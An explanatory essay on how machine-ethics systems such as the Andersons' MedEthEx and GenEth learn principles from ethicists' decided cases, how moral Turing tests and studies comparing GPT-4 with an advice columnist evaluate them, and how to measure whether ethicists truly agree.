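# Checking machine ethics against ethicists' consensus, and the Ethical Turing Test

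## How a machine learns an ethical principle from decided cases

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence that tries to make machines behave acceptably towards the people they deal with. A designer can write safe behaviour straight into the code, but the machine then holds no ethical rule. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, wanted a machine that holds an explicit ethical principle, consults it to choose its actions, and can cite it afterwards to explain its choice. Philosophers had not written down principles precise enough for this, so the Andersons had programs learn them from cases that ethicists had already decided. They then compared the learned principles with ethicists' judgements, most formally in 2014 with what they named an Ethical Turing Test, which compares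 a machine's choices in dilemmas with those of ethicists.

### Duties that conflict

The ethical theory behind the programs comes from the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross. Its central idea is the prima facie duty, an obligation that holds unless a stronger one overrides it in a particular case. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) imagines having promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose. If breaking the promise would allow him to help the victims of an accident, he should break it. The promise still counts, because he will feel some compunction and owe the friend some amends. His provisional list of these duties includes keeping promises, repairing wrongs, returning favours, doing good and not harming others.

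Ross offered no rule for deciding which duty takes priority. He thought that not harming people is generally a stronger duty than helping them, but that in a particular situation one can only study the facts until one forms "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more pressing. He likened this to judging a poem, since nobody deduces that a poem is beautiful on the whole from a list of its merits and faults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), the political philosopher John Rawls objected that a theory with no criteria for weighing its principles is "half a conception".

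The Andersons agree with Rawls here. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) argue that if intuition alone settles conflicts between duties, people can rationalise whatever they feel like doing by declaring that the duty in its favour is the most important. Their remedy also comes from Rawls, whose method of reflective equilibrium moves back and forth between verdicts on particular cases and general principles, making adjustments along the way. They collect dilemmas in which duties conflict but ethicists agree on the answer, use machine learning to abstract a principle from them, and then test the principle on further cases and refine it.

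Ross would have doubted that this could work in general, because he held that the rightness of an act depends on its whole nature. The Andersons' approach depends on a narrower idea, that a short rule might reproduce ethicists' conclusions within one type of dilemma, with a handful of duties and two possible actions, even if no rule could do so across all of moral life.

They built three programs on this plan. MedEthEx (2006) advises a health-care worker on whether to accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. EthEl, a prototype for the care of older people, uses the principle that MedEthEx learned to decide when to remind a patient to take medication and when to notify a human overseer of a refusal. GenEth (2014) starts with no fixed list of duties. An ethicist gives it cases from any field, and it builds the list along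 with the principle. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) applies the approach to both a simulated and a real robot.

### From a case to a row of numbers

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) shows the method most fully. It works through the dilemma of whether a car's automatic control should take over when the driver is speeding, straying out of the lane or about to hit something.

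Five features affect the answer, and each gives rise to a duty: to prevent a collision, to stay in lane, to respect the driver's autonomy, to keep within the speed limit, and to prevent imminent harm to people. For each possible action, the ethicist gives every duty a whole number, called a duty value, which is positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The size of the number, ignoring its sign, is the degree to which the action satisfies or violates the duty. Zero means the duty is not involved.

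Suppose the driver has been drifting in and out of the lane with nothing visible ahead. With the duties in the order just given, "take control" has the values (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) because there is no threat of collision, the car returns to its lane, and the driver loses some autonomy. "Do not take control" has the values (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). Subtracting the second set of values from the first gives (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). The collision duty cancels out because both actions satisfy it equally. Lane-keeping and autonomy still conflict, since taking control is better by 2 for lane-keeping and worse by 2 for autonomy.

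Nothing in those figures settles which of the two matters more. The verdict settles it, and here the verdict is to take control. GenEth therefore stores (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) as a correctly ordered pair, with the better action first, and it reverses the signs to get a wrongly ordered pair, (0, −2, 2, 0, 0). Every decided case yields one of each. The driving dilemma has six:

| Case | Verdict | Difference, better action minus worse (collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm) |
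|---|---|---|
| 1. An object lies ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane | Do not take control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. The driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3. The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | Do not take control | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4. A bale of hay lies ahead, there is no free lane, and a vehicle close behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly; the driver starts to brake | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
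| 5. The driver is far over the speed limit with no apparent excuse | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. A person is in the road, there is no free lane, and the driver has not begun to brake | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

Whoever assigns the numbers makes many of the ethical judgments before any learning starts. In Case 6, the collision value is zero although the car is about to strike someone, because "collision" here means damage to vehicles and the danger to the person counts as harm. The scale can also change as cases arrive. Duty values ranged from −1 to 1 until Case 4, when the ethicist widened the range for collision and harm to −2 to 2.

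GenEth prompts some of these changes itself. If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, the program detects a contradiction, and the ethicist has to find a feature that separates them or a finer gradation of an existing one. Anderson and Anderson regard this as a strength because it forces people to state what they think distinguishes the cases. But it also makes a good fit to the decided cases weaker evidence for the principle, since a verdict that does not fit can usually be made to fit by describing the case more finely.

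A simpler design would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the weighted differences. The Andersons rejected it, and two of MedEthEx's training cases show why. MedEthEx has three duties: preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. In one case, a patient refuses, on long-standing religious grounds, an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. The right answer is to accept his decision, and the difference is (−4, −4, 3). In the other, a patient with incurable cancer refuses further chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he is free of cancer. The right answer is to try again, and the difference is (2, 2, −2). If the weights are *h*, *g* and *a*, the antibiotic case requires 3*a* to exceed 4(*h* + *g*), which makes *a* greater than *h* + *g*. The chemotherapy case requires *a* to be less than *h* + *g*, so no positive weights can satisfy both.

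### The learning loop

GenEth instead learns a set of alternative conditions using inductive logic programming, which derives logical rules from examples marked true or false. The learned rule, or principle, is a list of clauses joined by "or". Each clause sets a lower bound for each of the five differences. A pair of actions satisfies a clause if every difference meets its bound, and the principle ranks the first action above the second if the pair satisfies at least one clause.

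1. Begin with a single clause whose bounds are all as low as they can go. It accepts every pair, in either order.
2. Raise the bounds until the clause accepts no wrongly ordered pair.
3. If that has shut out a correctly ordered pair, add a new clause with its bounds at the bottom, and raise them until it excludes every wrong pair while still admitting at least one of the lost ones.
4. Continue until the principle accepts all the correct pairs and none of the wrong ones.

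Case 1 involves only collision, lane and autonomy. The differences can range from −2 to 2, so the starting clause is (−2, −2, −2). Raising the autonomy bound by one step, to −1, excludes the reversed pair, which has −2 for autonomy, and still covers the correct pair, which has 2. At this stage the principle amounts to leaving the driver alone, regardless of the consequences.

Case 2, the drifting driver, contradicts the principle because the right action scores −2 for autonomy. The program starts again from the bottom and reaches a clause requiring at least −1 for both lane and autonomy. This clause excludes both reversed pairs but does not cover the drifting case, so the program adds a second clause requiring at least 1 for lane, which does. Case 3, the hospital run, adds speed and harm as features, but the principle stays the same because its clauses already order the pair correctly. Case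 4 requires a third clause, for collisions, and a new condition in the autonomy clause that the harm difference be at least −3.

After all six cases the principle has five clauses. One action is preferable to another if

- it does better on staying in lane by at least 1; or
- it does better on preventing a collision by at least 1; or
- it does better on preventing imminent harm by at least 1; or
- it does better on the speed limit by at least 1 and is no more than 1 worse on harm; or
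- it is no more than 1 worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

The speed clause handles the reckless driver of Case 5, and the last clause handles the lane change of Case 1 (the published paper swaps these two). Anderson and Anderson say in ordinary language that staying in lane is important, that collisions and harm to people should be avoided, and that speeding should be prevented unless it may be an attempt to save a life. A reader can trace any choice back to the clause that produced it, and the clause back to the case that made it necessary. This is largely why the Andersons preferred this technique to statistical methods, whose workings are harder to explain. They also thought the technique was better suited to a field where agreed examples are scarce.

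### Why only other cases can test the principle

The loop runs until the principle correctly orders every case it has learned from. The finished principle therefore always scores perfectly on those cases, so the score is no evidence that the principle is good.

The driving example shows how little it means for a principle to fit the cases it was learned from. After Case 4, the principle has three clauses and gets all four cases right, but it gets Cases 5 and 6 wrong. In Case 5, it leaves the reckless driver to carry on. In Case 6, where a person is in the road, not taking control differs from taking control by (0, 0, 2, 0, −2). The two actions are equal on lane, not taking control is better on autonomy, and the harm difference of −2 is above the bound of −3, so the pair passes the autonomy clause. The principle therefore ranks leaving the driver alone above saving the pedestrian. GenEth corrected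 both errors only because those cases came with their answers.

The finished principle has gaps. For example, a driver might swerve out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian when a control system could hold the car on course. Holding course is preferable under the lane clause, which has no condition about harm, while swerving is preferable under the harm clause. Since each action is preferable to the other under one clause, they are equally preferable in GenEth's scheme. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a principle drawn from so few cases does not cover everything an assisted-driving system might encounter, and they expect more cases to refine it.

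A serious check therefore has to separate cases by how they were used. A training case is a decided case from which the program learned the principle. A held-out case is one that the builders kept out of learning and saved for testing. MedEthEx, for example, learned from four of the 18 possible cases in its dilemma, which left 14. A consensus case is one on which ethicists agree, by some stated measure, about the right action. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) list consensus cases among the requirements of their method and hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists have reached no consensus.

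Two questions remain about any principle learned this way. The first is whether it gives the ethicists' answers on cases that were not used to learn it. The second is whether, if it does, this shows that the machine's choices are right or only that they agree with the people its builders asked.

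## Choosing whom the machine has to match

To check a principle on new cases, a builder needs someone's answers to compare it with. Engineers can usually test a machine more directly. A thermostat, for example, works if it turns on the heating when the room gets too cold, which can be checked with a thermometer. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) uses the thermostat to explain why a moral machine is hard to evaluate. Philosophers dispute whether objective moral values exist, and even those who believe in them concede that finding out what morality permits is much harder than spotting a giraffe in a photograph.

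Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 49 papers describing 48 systems, including the Andersons' programs, and classified how their builders evaluated them. Some builders compare a system's output with an outside standard, or ground truth. Others prove logically that the system obeys its specification, work through a few example scenarios, or report that the results look reasonable. Some publish no evaluation. A proof still needs a standard, because someone has to write the specification and other people have to accept it. A report that the results look reasonable needs one too. In 2007 the Andersons wrote that a neural network built by the philosopher Marcello Guarini, which had learned from cases of killing and letting die, gave "plausible responses" to new cases, but readers could not tell who had to find them plausible.

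According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, a ground truth can come from the law, ordinary people or experts in ethics. The law is the easiest to look up, and it suits some fields well. For example, designers can require a weapon to follow the laws of war. But the law doesn't cover most of everyday morality. Lying is usually legal, yet people would be outraged by a machine that constantly deceived them. The law is also little help in deciding, as EthEl must, how long to wait before reminding a patient to take a pill.

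People therefore have to supply the standard for most of what a care robot or an advice program does. The main proposals differ on which people should do this and whether the machine has to imitate, equal or agree with them.

### Passing for a person

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an imitation game to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to discuss. A judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer, and tries to work out which is the computer. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested the moral Turing test, a version in which the conversation covers only morality. The machine counts as a moral agent if the judges cannot identify it more often than they would by guessing.

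An Ethical Turing Test is attractive because nobody has to define morality first. Stahl points out in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004) that philosophers are unlikely to agree on what makes an agent moral, but observers can at least find out whether a computer passes for a moral being. Stahl still expected the computers of the time to fail, because they processed data without understanding what the data meant.

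Passing for a person, however, is a poor measure of moral quality. A judge may recognise a machine by its vocabulary or the length of its answers, which have nothing to do with ethics. A machine can also talk well about morality and behave badly. Thomas and Hussain (2023) press this objection hardest in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, where they distinguish calling an action right or wrong from performing a right or wrong action. Someone who never helps anybody can still correctly say that helping people in need is good.

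Allen, Varner and Zinser saw this problem themselves and proposed a revised version, in which the judge reads paired descriptions of what a human and a machine actually did, with identifying details removed. Thomas and Hussain reply that a description of an action is not the action. That objection is weaker here, because the descriptions report real conduct and mislead the judge only if they are false or leave out something important. It is stronger against any test that gives a machine imaginary dilemmas, including the one the Andersons later ran, because a program that picks the right action in the test may control a robot that does something else.

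The revised version has a different fault, which its inventors also noticed. A machine that consistently behaved better than people would fail because it would be easy to recognise. Philosophers still disagree about whether imitation can be the basis of a moral test. Bohn defends the idea in *The Moral Turing Test* and published a further defence in 2025.

### Being no worse than a person

Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore gave the judge a different question. In their comparative moral Turing test, the judge no longer tries to find the machine. The test works as follows:

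1. Take a dilemma that both a human and a machine have faced, and write down what each of them did.
2. Remove everything from the two descriptions that would show which agent is the machine.
3. Give the pair to a judge, who says whether one agent acted less morally than the other.
4. Repeat this with many pairs. The machine passes if the judges do not pick it as the less moral agent significantly more often than they pick the human.

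A machine that stands out for its good behaviour now passes. It does not have to explain its decisions, so the test also suits a machine that acts without talking. The test still does not need a definition of right conduct, but disagreement about ethics returns when someone has to choose the judges. Judges who care most about consequences might pass a machine that judges who care most about rights would reject.

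Whether judges name the machine as the less moral agent "significantly more often" depends partly on how many verdicts they give. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If the judges give only ten verdicts and eight name the machine, it passes, because a fair coin comes up heads eight or more times in ten throws about 5.5% of the time. With 1,000 verdicts, a machine named only 54% of the time would fail. A small test is therefore easier to pass than a large one. Medical researchers who want to show that a cheap drug is no worse than an established one avoid this problem by deciding in advance how much worse it may be, then collecting enough data to rule out a larger difference. The comparative test has no such margin.

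Counting verdicts over many pairs can also hide rare but serious failures. A machine that behaved slightly better than people in 95 dilemmas and appallingly in five would pass easily.

Allen, Varner and Zinser warned that ordinary human conduct is a low standard. People are typically far from morally ideal, so a machine could pass the test and still behave much worse than most people would want. For example, if the typical person who finds a wallet keeps the cash, a machine that does the same is no worse than that person.

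### Matching the public

One reply to this warning is that ordinary people are a better guide than it suggests if there are enough of them. In 2005 the computer scientists Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki, who were working on the safety of household robots, questioned whether robots should obey rules decided by ethicists, since those rules might not be universal. They thought it might be safer for machines to imitate "millions, not a few", reasoning that most people behave ethically without studying ethics. They proposed a program that would search the web for opinions, usual behaviour, common consequences and exceptions. It would count the ethically relevant words near a description of an action and place the action on a scale from good to bad.

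A much larger attempt followed in 2021, when Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi. They had trained a neural network on about 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgments, many of them collected from crowd workers. Visitors to a website could describe a situation in a sentence and receive a short verdict, such as that the action was wrong or acceptable. Visitors soon found that some verdicts were prejudiced or changed with the wording. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as an experiment in teaching a machine how people judge, and they acknowledge its biases and inconsistencies.

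Using the public as the standard has advantages. Its judgments are cheap to collect in large numbers, they cover situations that no ethicist has written about, and nobody has to explain why a small group of professionals should decide how everyone's robots behave. Tolmeijer and colleagues raise two objections. Moral opinion varies between cultures and can divide a single country roughly in half, as abortion does in the United States. Broad agreement can also be wrong, since people in much of the world broadly agreed that slavery was acceptable until about a century and a half ago. The Andersons also doubt that Rzepka and Araki's plan would satisfy users, who may well demand better than average conduct from a machine.

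### Matching trained ethicists

The Andersons began their own 2007 proposal by warning that typical human conduct is a low bar. They still compared a machine with a human in the same dilemma, but they replaced the ordinary person's behaviour with a trained ethicist's advice. An ethicist who gives excellent advice about generosity but is personally stingy would therefore still serve as the standard.

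The Andersons give several reasons for trusting ethicists more than other people. They regard ethics as a field that takes much study and experience, though it looks easy because everyone makes ethical decisions every day. Ordinary people also favour themselves and those close to them, and they get carried away by emotion, while an ethicist who comments on somebody else's dilemma has less at stake. But most of these advantages do not depend on professional training. Rawls, whose method the Andersons borrow, asked in 1951 for the judgments of competent people, meaning those who are reasonable, informed and sympathetic and have nothing to gain from the answer, so a careful nurse or magistrate might qualify.

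The Andersons also demanded that the machine and the ethicist each make their principles transparent so that others can compare them. Two agents can choose the same action for different reasons. One health-care worker might accept a patient's refusal of an antibiotic out of respect for his religious convictions, and another because arguing with him takes too long. The Andersons hold that a machine without principles to justify its judgments lacks something essential to being an ethical agent, and liken this to Kant's distinction between acting from a sense of duty and merely acting in accordance with it.

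That demand is hard to meet. The principle that MedEthEx learned allows a health-care worker to challenge a patient's refusal only if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either some harm or a severe loss of benefit. To the Andersons' knowledge, nobody had stated this principle before. They present this as an achievement, but it also means that ethicists had no principle of their own to compare with the machine's. An ethicist could make one up for the comparison, but Ross would have doubted that the ethicist had actually used it to reach the verdict.

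Tolmeijer and colleagues also object to the expert standard because ethicists are sometimes deeply divided on fundamental moral issues and because other philosophers have questioned whether ethicists have any special expertise. Surveys of ethicists' opinions provide evidence of how much they disagree. The Andersons respond to this disagreement by consulting ethicists only on dilemmas where they agree.

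Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that in many domains dilemmas rarely arise, and experts and the public widely agree about decent behaviour. If so, ethicists add little in those domains, because a survey of the public would give the same answers for less money. Consulting ethicists is worth the extra money only where they agree with one another and ordinary people tend to get the answer wrong. Such cases probably exist in medicine, where people who have never thought about informed consent may be too quick to override a competent patient who refuses life-saving treatment.

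A test that asks the machine to agree with ethicists, instead of asking judges which of the two did better, also counts every departure from the ethicist's answer as a mistake, even when the machine is right. Allen, Varner and Zinser designed their comparative test to stop penalising a machine for being better than the human, and the Andersons' proposal reintroduces that penalty. It is tolerable only if ethicists are nearly always right about the cases in the test, which is another reason to choose cases on which they agree.

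Choosing ethicists as the standard also leaves open which ones to ask. In professions with an ethics board, the board is an obvious candidate. Bruce McLaren's program SIROCCO (2003) takes a new problem in engineering ethics and looks up the principles and past cases that bear on it. It retrieved relevant cases successfully but did less well than an ethical review board given the same task. The comparison concerned the material a person would need to reach a decision. SIROCCO leaves the decision to the person because McLaren thought moral problems were too ill-defined for a program to solve.

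### What the experiments on language models measured

Language models changed what researchers could test because they can write moral advice in ordinary prose about almost any problem. Several experiments have since compared their answers with people's. The results are easy to misread because three measurements can all look like a moral Turing test. *Matching* means the machine and the human recommend the same action. *Preference* means readers rate one answer above the other. *Detection* means readers can tell which answer came from the machine.

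One dilemma in these experiments shows how two advisers can match on one measurement and differ on others. A man has a trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month. He has been married for ten years, has told his spouse that he is a consultant, and wonders whether to confess. If two advisers both tell him to confess, their verdicts match, even if readers much prefer one letter and can easily tell that a machine wrote it.

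That dilemma comes from "The Ethicist", an advice column that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah writes for the *New York Times*. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, a study from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) took 20 dilemmas from the column between May and August 2023 and had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer each one. This version was trained on text up to September 2021, so it could not have seen Appiah's replies. They gave it one of his other replies as a sample of style and adjusted their instructions until its answers resembled his in length and layout. They generated only one answer to each dilemma.

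Some raters saw one answer at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7, imagining that the dilemma was their own. Others saw both answers and had to choose the more useful. Nobody told them that a machine had written any of the advice. The raters were people recruited through the online platform Prolific, Wharton MBA students, and 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi).

| Raters | Average score, Appiah | Average score, GPT-4 | Times raters chose Appiah | Times raters chose GPT-4 |
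|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 206 | 311 (60%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 128 | 135 (51%) |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 49 | 61 (55%) |

The scores are almost identical in every group, and only the online participants showed a significant preference when they had to choose. The expert sample is too small to support Terwiesch and Meincke's conclusion that experts have no preference between the two. Only 12 experts made choices, 110 in all. Even if each choice were independent, the true share preferring GPT-4 could be anywhere from about 46% to 65%, which includes the 60% found among the online participants. The scores in the expert row come from 60 ratings by six people.

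The experiment measured preference for advice that seemed useful. Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge that "useful" might mean several things, such as practical or compassionate. They also point out that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 to be agreeable, and that an average score penalises controversial advice. They suggest that a person with a dilemma might gain more from two opposed answers, one rated 1 and the other 7, than from one comfortable answer rated 5. This matters when such ratings are used to validate a machine, because the right advice is sometimes unwelcome. Terwiesch and Meincke did not formally test whether people could identify the machine's answers, although several experts wrote to say how hard this was.

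Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) measured first preference and then detection in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. To their knowledge, nobody had systematically run either the moral Turing test or its comparative variant. They took ten short scenarios from earlier work by Aharoni and others, five about moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five about breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each act was or was not wrong, and trained raters picked the best answers. They compared these with GPT-4's first answer to each scenario. They corrected the grammar in both sets and removed phrases such as "in my opinion", because nearly all of GPT-4's answers had begun that way.

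The 286 participants in the final analysis were broadly representative of American adults in age, sex and ethnicity. They first compared the two answers to each scenario on ten qualities, without knowing where the answers came from. Only seven guessed that any passage was not written by a person. Participants rated GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, fair, trustworthy, intelligent and rational, and agreed with them more. Their ratings of the two sets of answers did not differ significantly on compassion, emotion or bias. The preference for GPT-4 was consistent but moderate. When asked which answer they agreed with more, the average participant chose GPT-4's in about two more of the ten pairs than the student's.

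Then Aharoni and colleagues revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, and asked the participants to identify it. They did better than chance overall, and 80% of them were right in more than half of the pairs. Accuracy ranged from 58% for a scenario about setting a fire to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a shop. When asked how the answers differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, against 324 for the students'. GPT-4 therefore failed the detection test even though it had passed a preference test with the same texts and judges. The order of the two stages mattered because people are less inclined to agree with a moral judgment when they believe a machine made it.

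That preference test set a low bar because the human opponents were undergraduates at the start of a philosophy course, a problem Allen, Varner and Zinser had warned about. The scenarios were also clear cases, such as armed robbery, rather than dilemmas, so participants were judging how well each author explained a verdict.

In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues published a harder comparison, again with Appiah as the human adviser. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 900 participants rated advice from Appiah and from the newer model GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas from his column. They rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, while ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. Dillion and colleagues argue that AI can therefore pass the comparative test. Participants also often identified which advice came from the machine, so here too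 the model did better at being preferred than at passing as human.

Replacing undergraduates with a leading philosopher raised the standard for the answers but not for the judges, who were still members of the public. If the public's moral sense is unreliable, so is their verdict on Appiah. A builder has to choose both whose answers the machine must match and who judges the result. Of the three teams, only Terwiesch and Meincke used expert judges, and they had 18.

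Neither Terwiesch and Meincke nor Aharoni and colleagues report how often the model and the human reached the same verdict, which is the comparison the Andersons had in mind. GPT-4 could have outscored Appiah by recommending what he advised against, or by giving the same advice in all 20 cases in warmer language. The Andersons' 2014 test compared only choices of action, so style played no part.

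## Establishing that ethicists agree on a case

Ross called the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people the data of ethics, as sense-perceptions are the data of a natural science. Scientists report who took their measurements, how many they took and how closely the readings agreed. Researchers who learn a principle from ethicists' verdicts, and then test it against more verdicts, likewise need to report who gave them, how many there were and how closely they agreed. The Andersons reported little of this for the cases their programs learned from.

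### Where MedEthEx's answers came from

Anderson and colleagues name two sources for MedEthEx's answers. One is ten pages of *Deciding for Others*, a 1989 book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock on making decisions for patients who cannot make their own. The other is the project ethicist, "whose views reflect a general consensus". They do not mention asking anyone else.

In 2007 the Andersons wrote that they drew the answers from Buchanan and Brock's discussion of similar cases and "made the assumption" that bioethicists agreed on them. Later in the same article they reported that the principle gave the correct answer in the 14 held-out cases, "as verified by the consensus of ethicists", but this was the consensus they had assumed.

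Buchanan and Brock's book is a respectable source, but it is weak evidence of agreement. Co-authors settle their differences before they publish, so the two of them count as one opinion. The project team drew on the book, so the project ethicist's verdicts are not an independent second opinion. The book also addresses a different question from MedEthEx. Buchanan and Brock ask when a patient is competent enough for a doctor to be bound by the patient's choice, and they argue that the standard should be stricter when the choice is more dangerous. In MedEthEx, the patient is already competent and the question is whether to try again to persuade him. Other bioethicists also disputed Buchanan and Brock's view. Mark Wicclair, for example, objected in 1991 to making the standard of competence depend on risk.

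In one training case, a patient has a virus that will run its course, and he refuses a medicine that would ease some symptoms because he has heard untrue rumours that it is unsafe. Anderson and colleagues think the doctor should accept his refusal, since the medicine would do too little good to justify trying to change his mind. Another ethicist could easily disagree, because by Anderson and colleagues' own definition a fully autonomous decision requires sufficient understanding, and the doctor could correct the rumour in a minute.

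The principle MedEthEx learned depends on that verdict. In a companion case, a depressed patient refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face, although it could transform his life, and the right answer is to try again to change his mind. From these two cases, the program learned that a severe loss of benefit justifies challenging a refusal but a slight loss does not. If ethicists reversed their verdict in the rumour case, the program would learn to challenge a refusal over a slight loss too.

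Anderson and colleagues chose medicine partly because they believed that biomedical ethicists agree more than ethicists in other applied fields. The Andersons later explained that biomedical ethicists have discussed more real cases and share a defensible goal in the patient's health, whereas a business may only want profit and a lawyer may have a guilty client. The claim is plausible, but they offered no figures to support it. They also did not assume that the agreement extended across the whole field. MedEthEx leaves out justice, the fourth duty in the standard list for biomedical ethics, and Anderson and colleagues hoped to find out later how far bioethicists agreed on cases involving it.

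Their method also requires builders to "find or create" dilemmas on which ethicists have reached a consensus. Nobody can look up the consensus on a newly created case, so the builder has to ask ethicists about it or guess from similar cases. The Andersons guessed when they built MedEthEx.

### Where GenEth's answers came from

In Anderson and Anderson's general account of GenEth, a consensus of ethicists determines which action is preferable. In their step-by-step account of the driving dilemma, however, "the ethicist" alone decides which features matter and how much. They do not report how many people agreed on the six driving verdicts. Their project website, *Machine Ethics*, lists establishing general agreement on cases as a separate step before the builder works out the duties, but the published driving example has no such step.

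GenEth's case format also doesn't record votes, so a unanimous verdict looks the same as one with a bare majority. Anderson and Anderson suggest attaching a degree of certainty to each clause of the principle, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind its training cases. A builder would then have to ask several ethicists about every case and record their votes.

Counting verdicts would still miss some disagreements. Anderson and Anderson point out that ethicists can disagree about which features are relevant, the degree to which a feature is present, and how much weight it deserves. Two ethicists who disagree about degree may still choose the same action, and GenEth learns from the degrees as well as the choice.

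A disagreement about one number in one case can change the machine's answer in another, even when every ethicist gives the same verdict on both. In Case 4, the bale of hay, the ethicist gave harm a value of 2 if the system takes control and −2 if it does not, a difference of 4. Suppose a second ethicist agreed that the system should take control but thought the danger less extreme, and used 1 and −1, a difference of 2. GenEth would then most likely have required a harm difference of at least −1 in its autonomy clause, instead of −3. With that stricter bound, the four-case principle would have ranked neither action above the other in Case 6, instead of ranking leaving the driver alone above saving the pedestrian.

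In 2015 Anderson and Anderson predicted that consensus was likely to emerge in many of the areas where autonomous machines will probably work, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. They have a point, since a care robot has few interests of its own to weigh against the patient's. But many questions about how machines should act are also questions about how people should act. Whether a robot should tell a nurse that a patient has refused a pill is a question about paternalism, which ethicists disagreed about long before there were care robots.

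### Measuring agreement

A builder who wants evidence of consensus has to ask several ethicists and have each answer alone, without seeing the machine's answer or the project ethicist's. They should all read the same description of the case and rate the duties as well as choose an action. They should also be able to say that neither action is clearly better, because otherwise the builder will count people who have no settled view as supporters of one side.

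The builder also needs to set a threshold for agreement before collecting the answers, because it is tempting to choose one afterwards that the favoured cases meet. Medical researchers face the same problem when they write guidelines. Many use the Delphi method (unrelated to the AI system called Delphi), in which experts answer anonymous questionnaires over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In 2014, Ivan Diamond and colleagues reviewed 98 such studies and found a median threshold of 75% agreement among those that defined consensus as a percentage.

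Anderson and Anderson used a much weaker standard for their panel of five ethicists. In all 28 dilemmas a majority of the panel agreed with GenEth, and they took this to show a consensus among the ethicists. But five people who must choose between two actions always produce a majority, because five is an odd number. They would do so if they tossed coins. Five coins can fall in 32 equally likely ways, which divide as follows:

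| Split among five people | Number of ways | Chance if they toss coins | Share of pairs who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 2 | 6.25% | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 10 | 31.25% | 0.6 |
| 3–2 | 20 | 62.5% | 0.4 |

If five ethicists answered by tossing coins, a three-to-two majority would be the most likely result. The Andersons' panel was unanimous in 17 of the 28 dilemmas, while coin tossers would be unanimous in about two. The panel's majority also sided with GenEth every time, which coin tossers would not do. But that is evidence that the ethicists agreed with the machine, and a three-to-two majority can agree with it while the ethicists remain divided.

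Even a unanimous panel of five ethicists is weak evidence that the profession agrees. If only 55% of all ethicists favoured an action, five chosen at random would all favour it about 5% of the time. By the usual 5% convention, a unanimous panel of five therefore rules out only support below about 55%. Showing in the same way that at least 90% of ethicists favour an action would take 29 unanimous answers.

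Coin flips are also a crude model of chance agreement, because people may lean towards one action whatever the case. When several people sort the same cases into categories, the usual correction is Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971. It compares the panel's agreement with the agreement expected if its members kept their overall leanings but ignored the differences between cases. For *N* cases and *n* ethicists, let *n*ᵢⱼ be the number of ethicists who gave answer *j* to case *i*.

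1. For each case, find the share of pairs of ethicists who agree: *P*ᵢ = Σⱼ *n*ᵢⱼ(*n*ᵢⱼ − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].
2. Average *P*ᵢ over all the cases to get the observed agreement, *P*.
3. Find the share of all answers that went to each option: *p*ⱼ = Σᵢ *n*ᵢⱼ / (*Nn*).
4. Square these shares and add them to get the agreement expected by chance: *P*ₑ = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ².
5. Then κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

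Kappa is 1 when the ethicists agree on every case, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose five ethicists judge ten cases and are unanimous on six, split 4–1 on three and split 3–2 on one. The observed agreement is (6 × 1 + 3 × 0.6 + 0.4) / 10 = 0.82. If 26 of the 50 answers were "accept the refusal" and 24 were "try again", the agreement expected by chance is about 0.50 and kappa is about 0.64. If the splits were the same but the majority chose "accept" in every case, 45 of the 50 answers would be "accept". The agreement expected by chance would then be 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, equal to the observed agreement, so kappa would be 0. Ethicists who said "accept" nine times out of ten without reading the cases would typically produce the same pattern.

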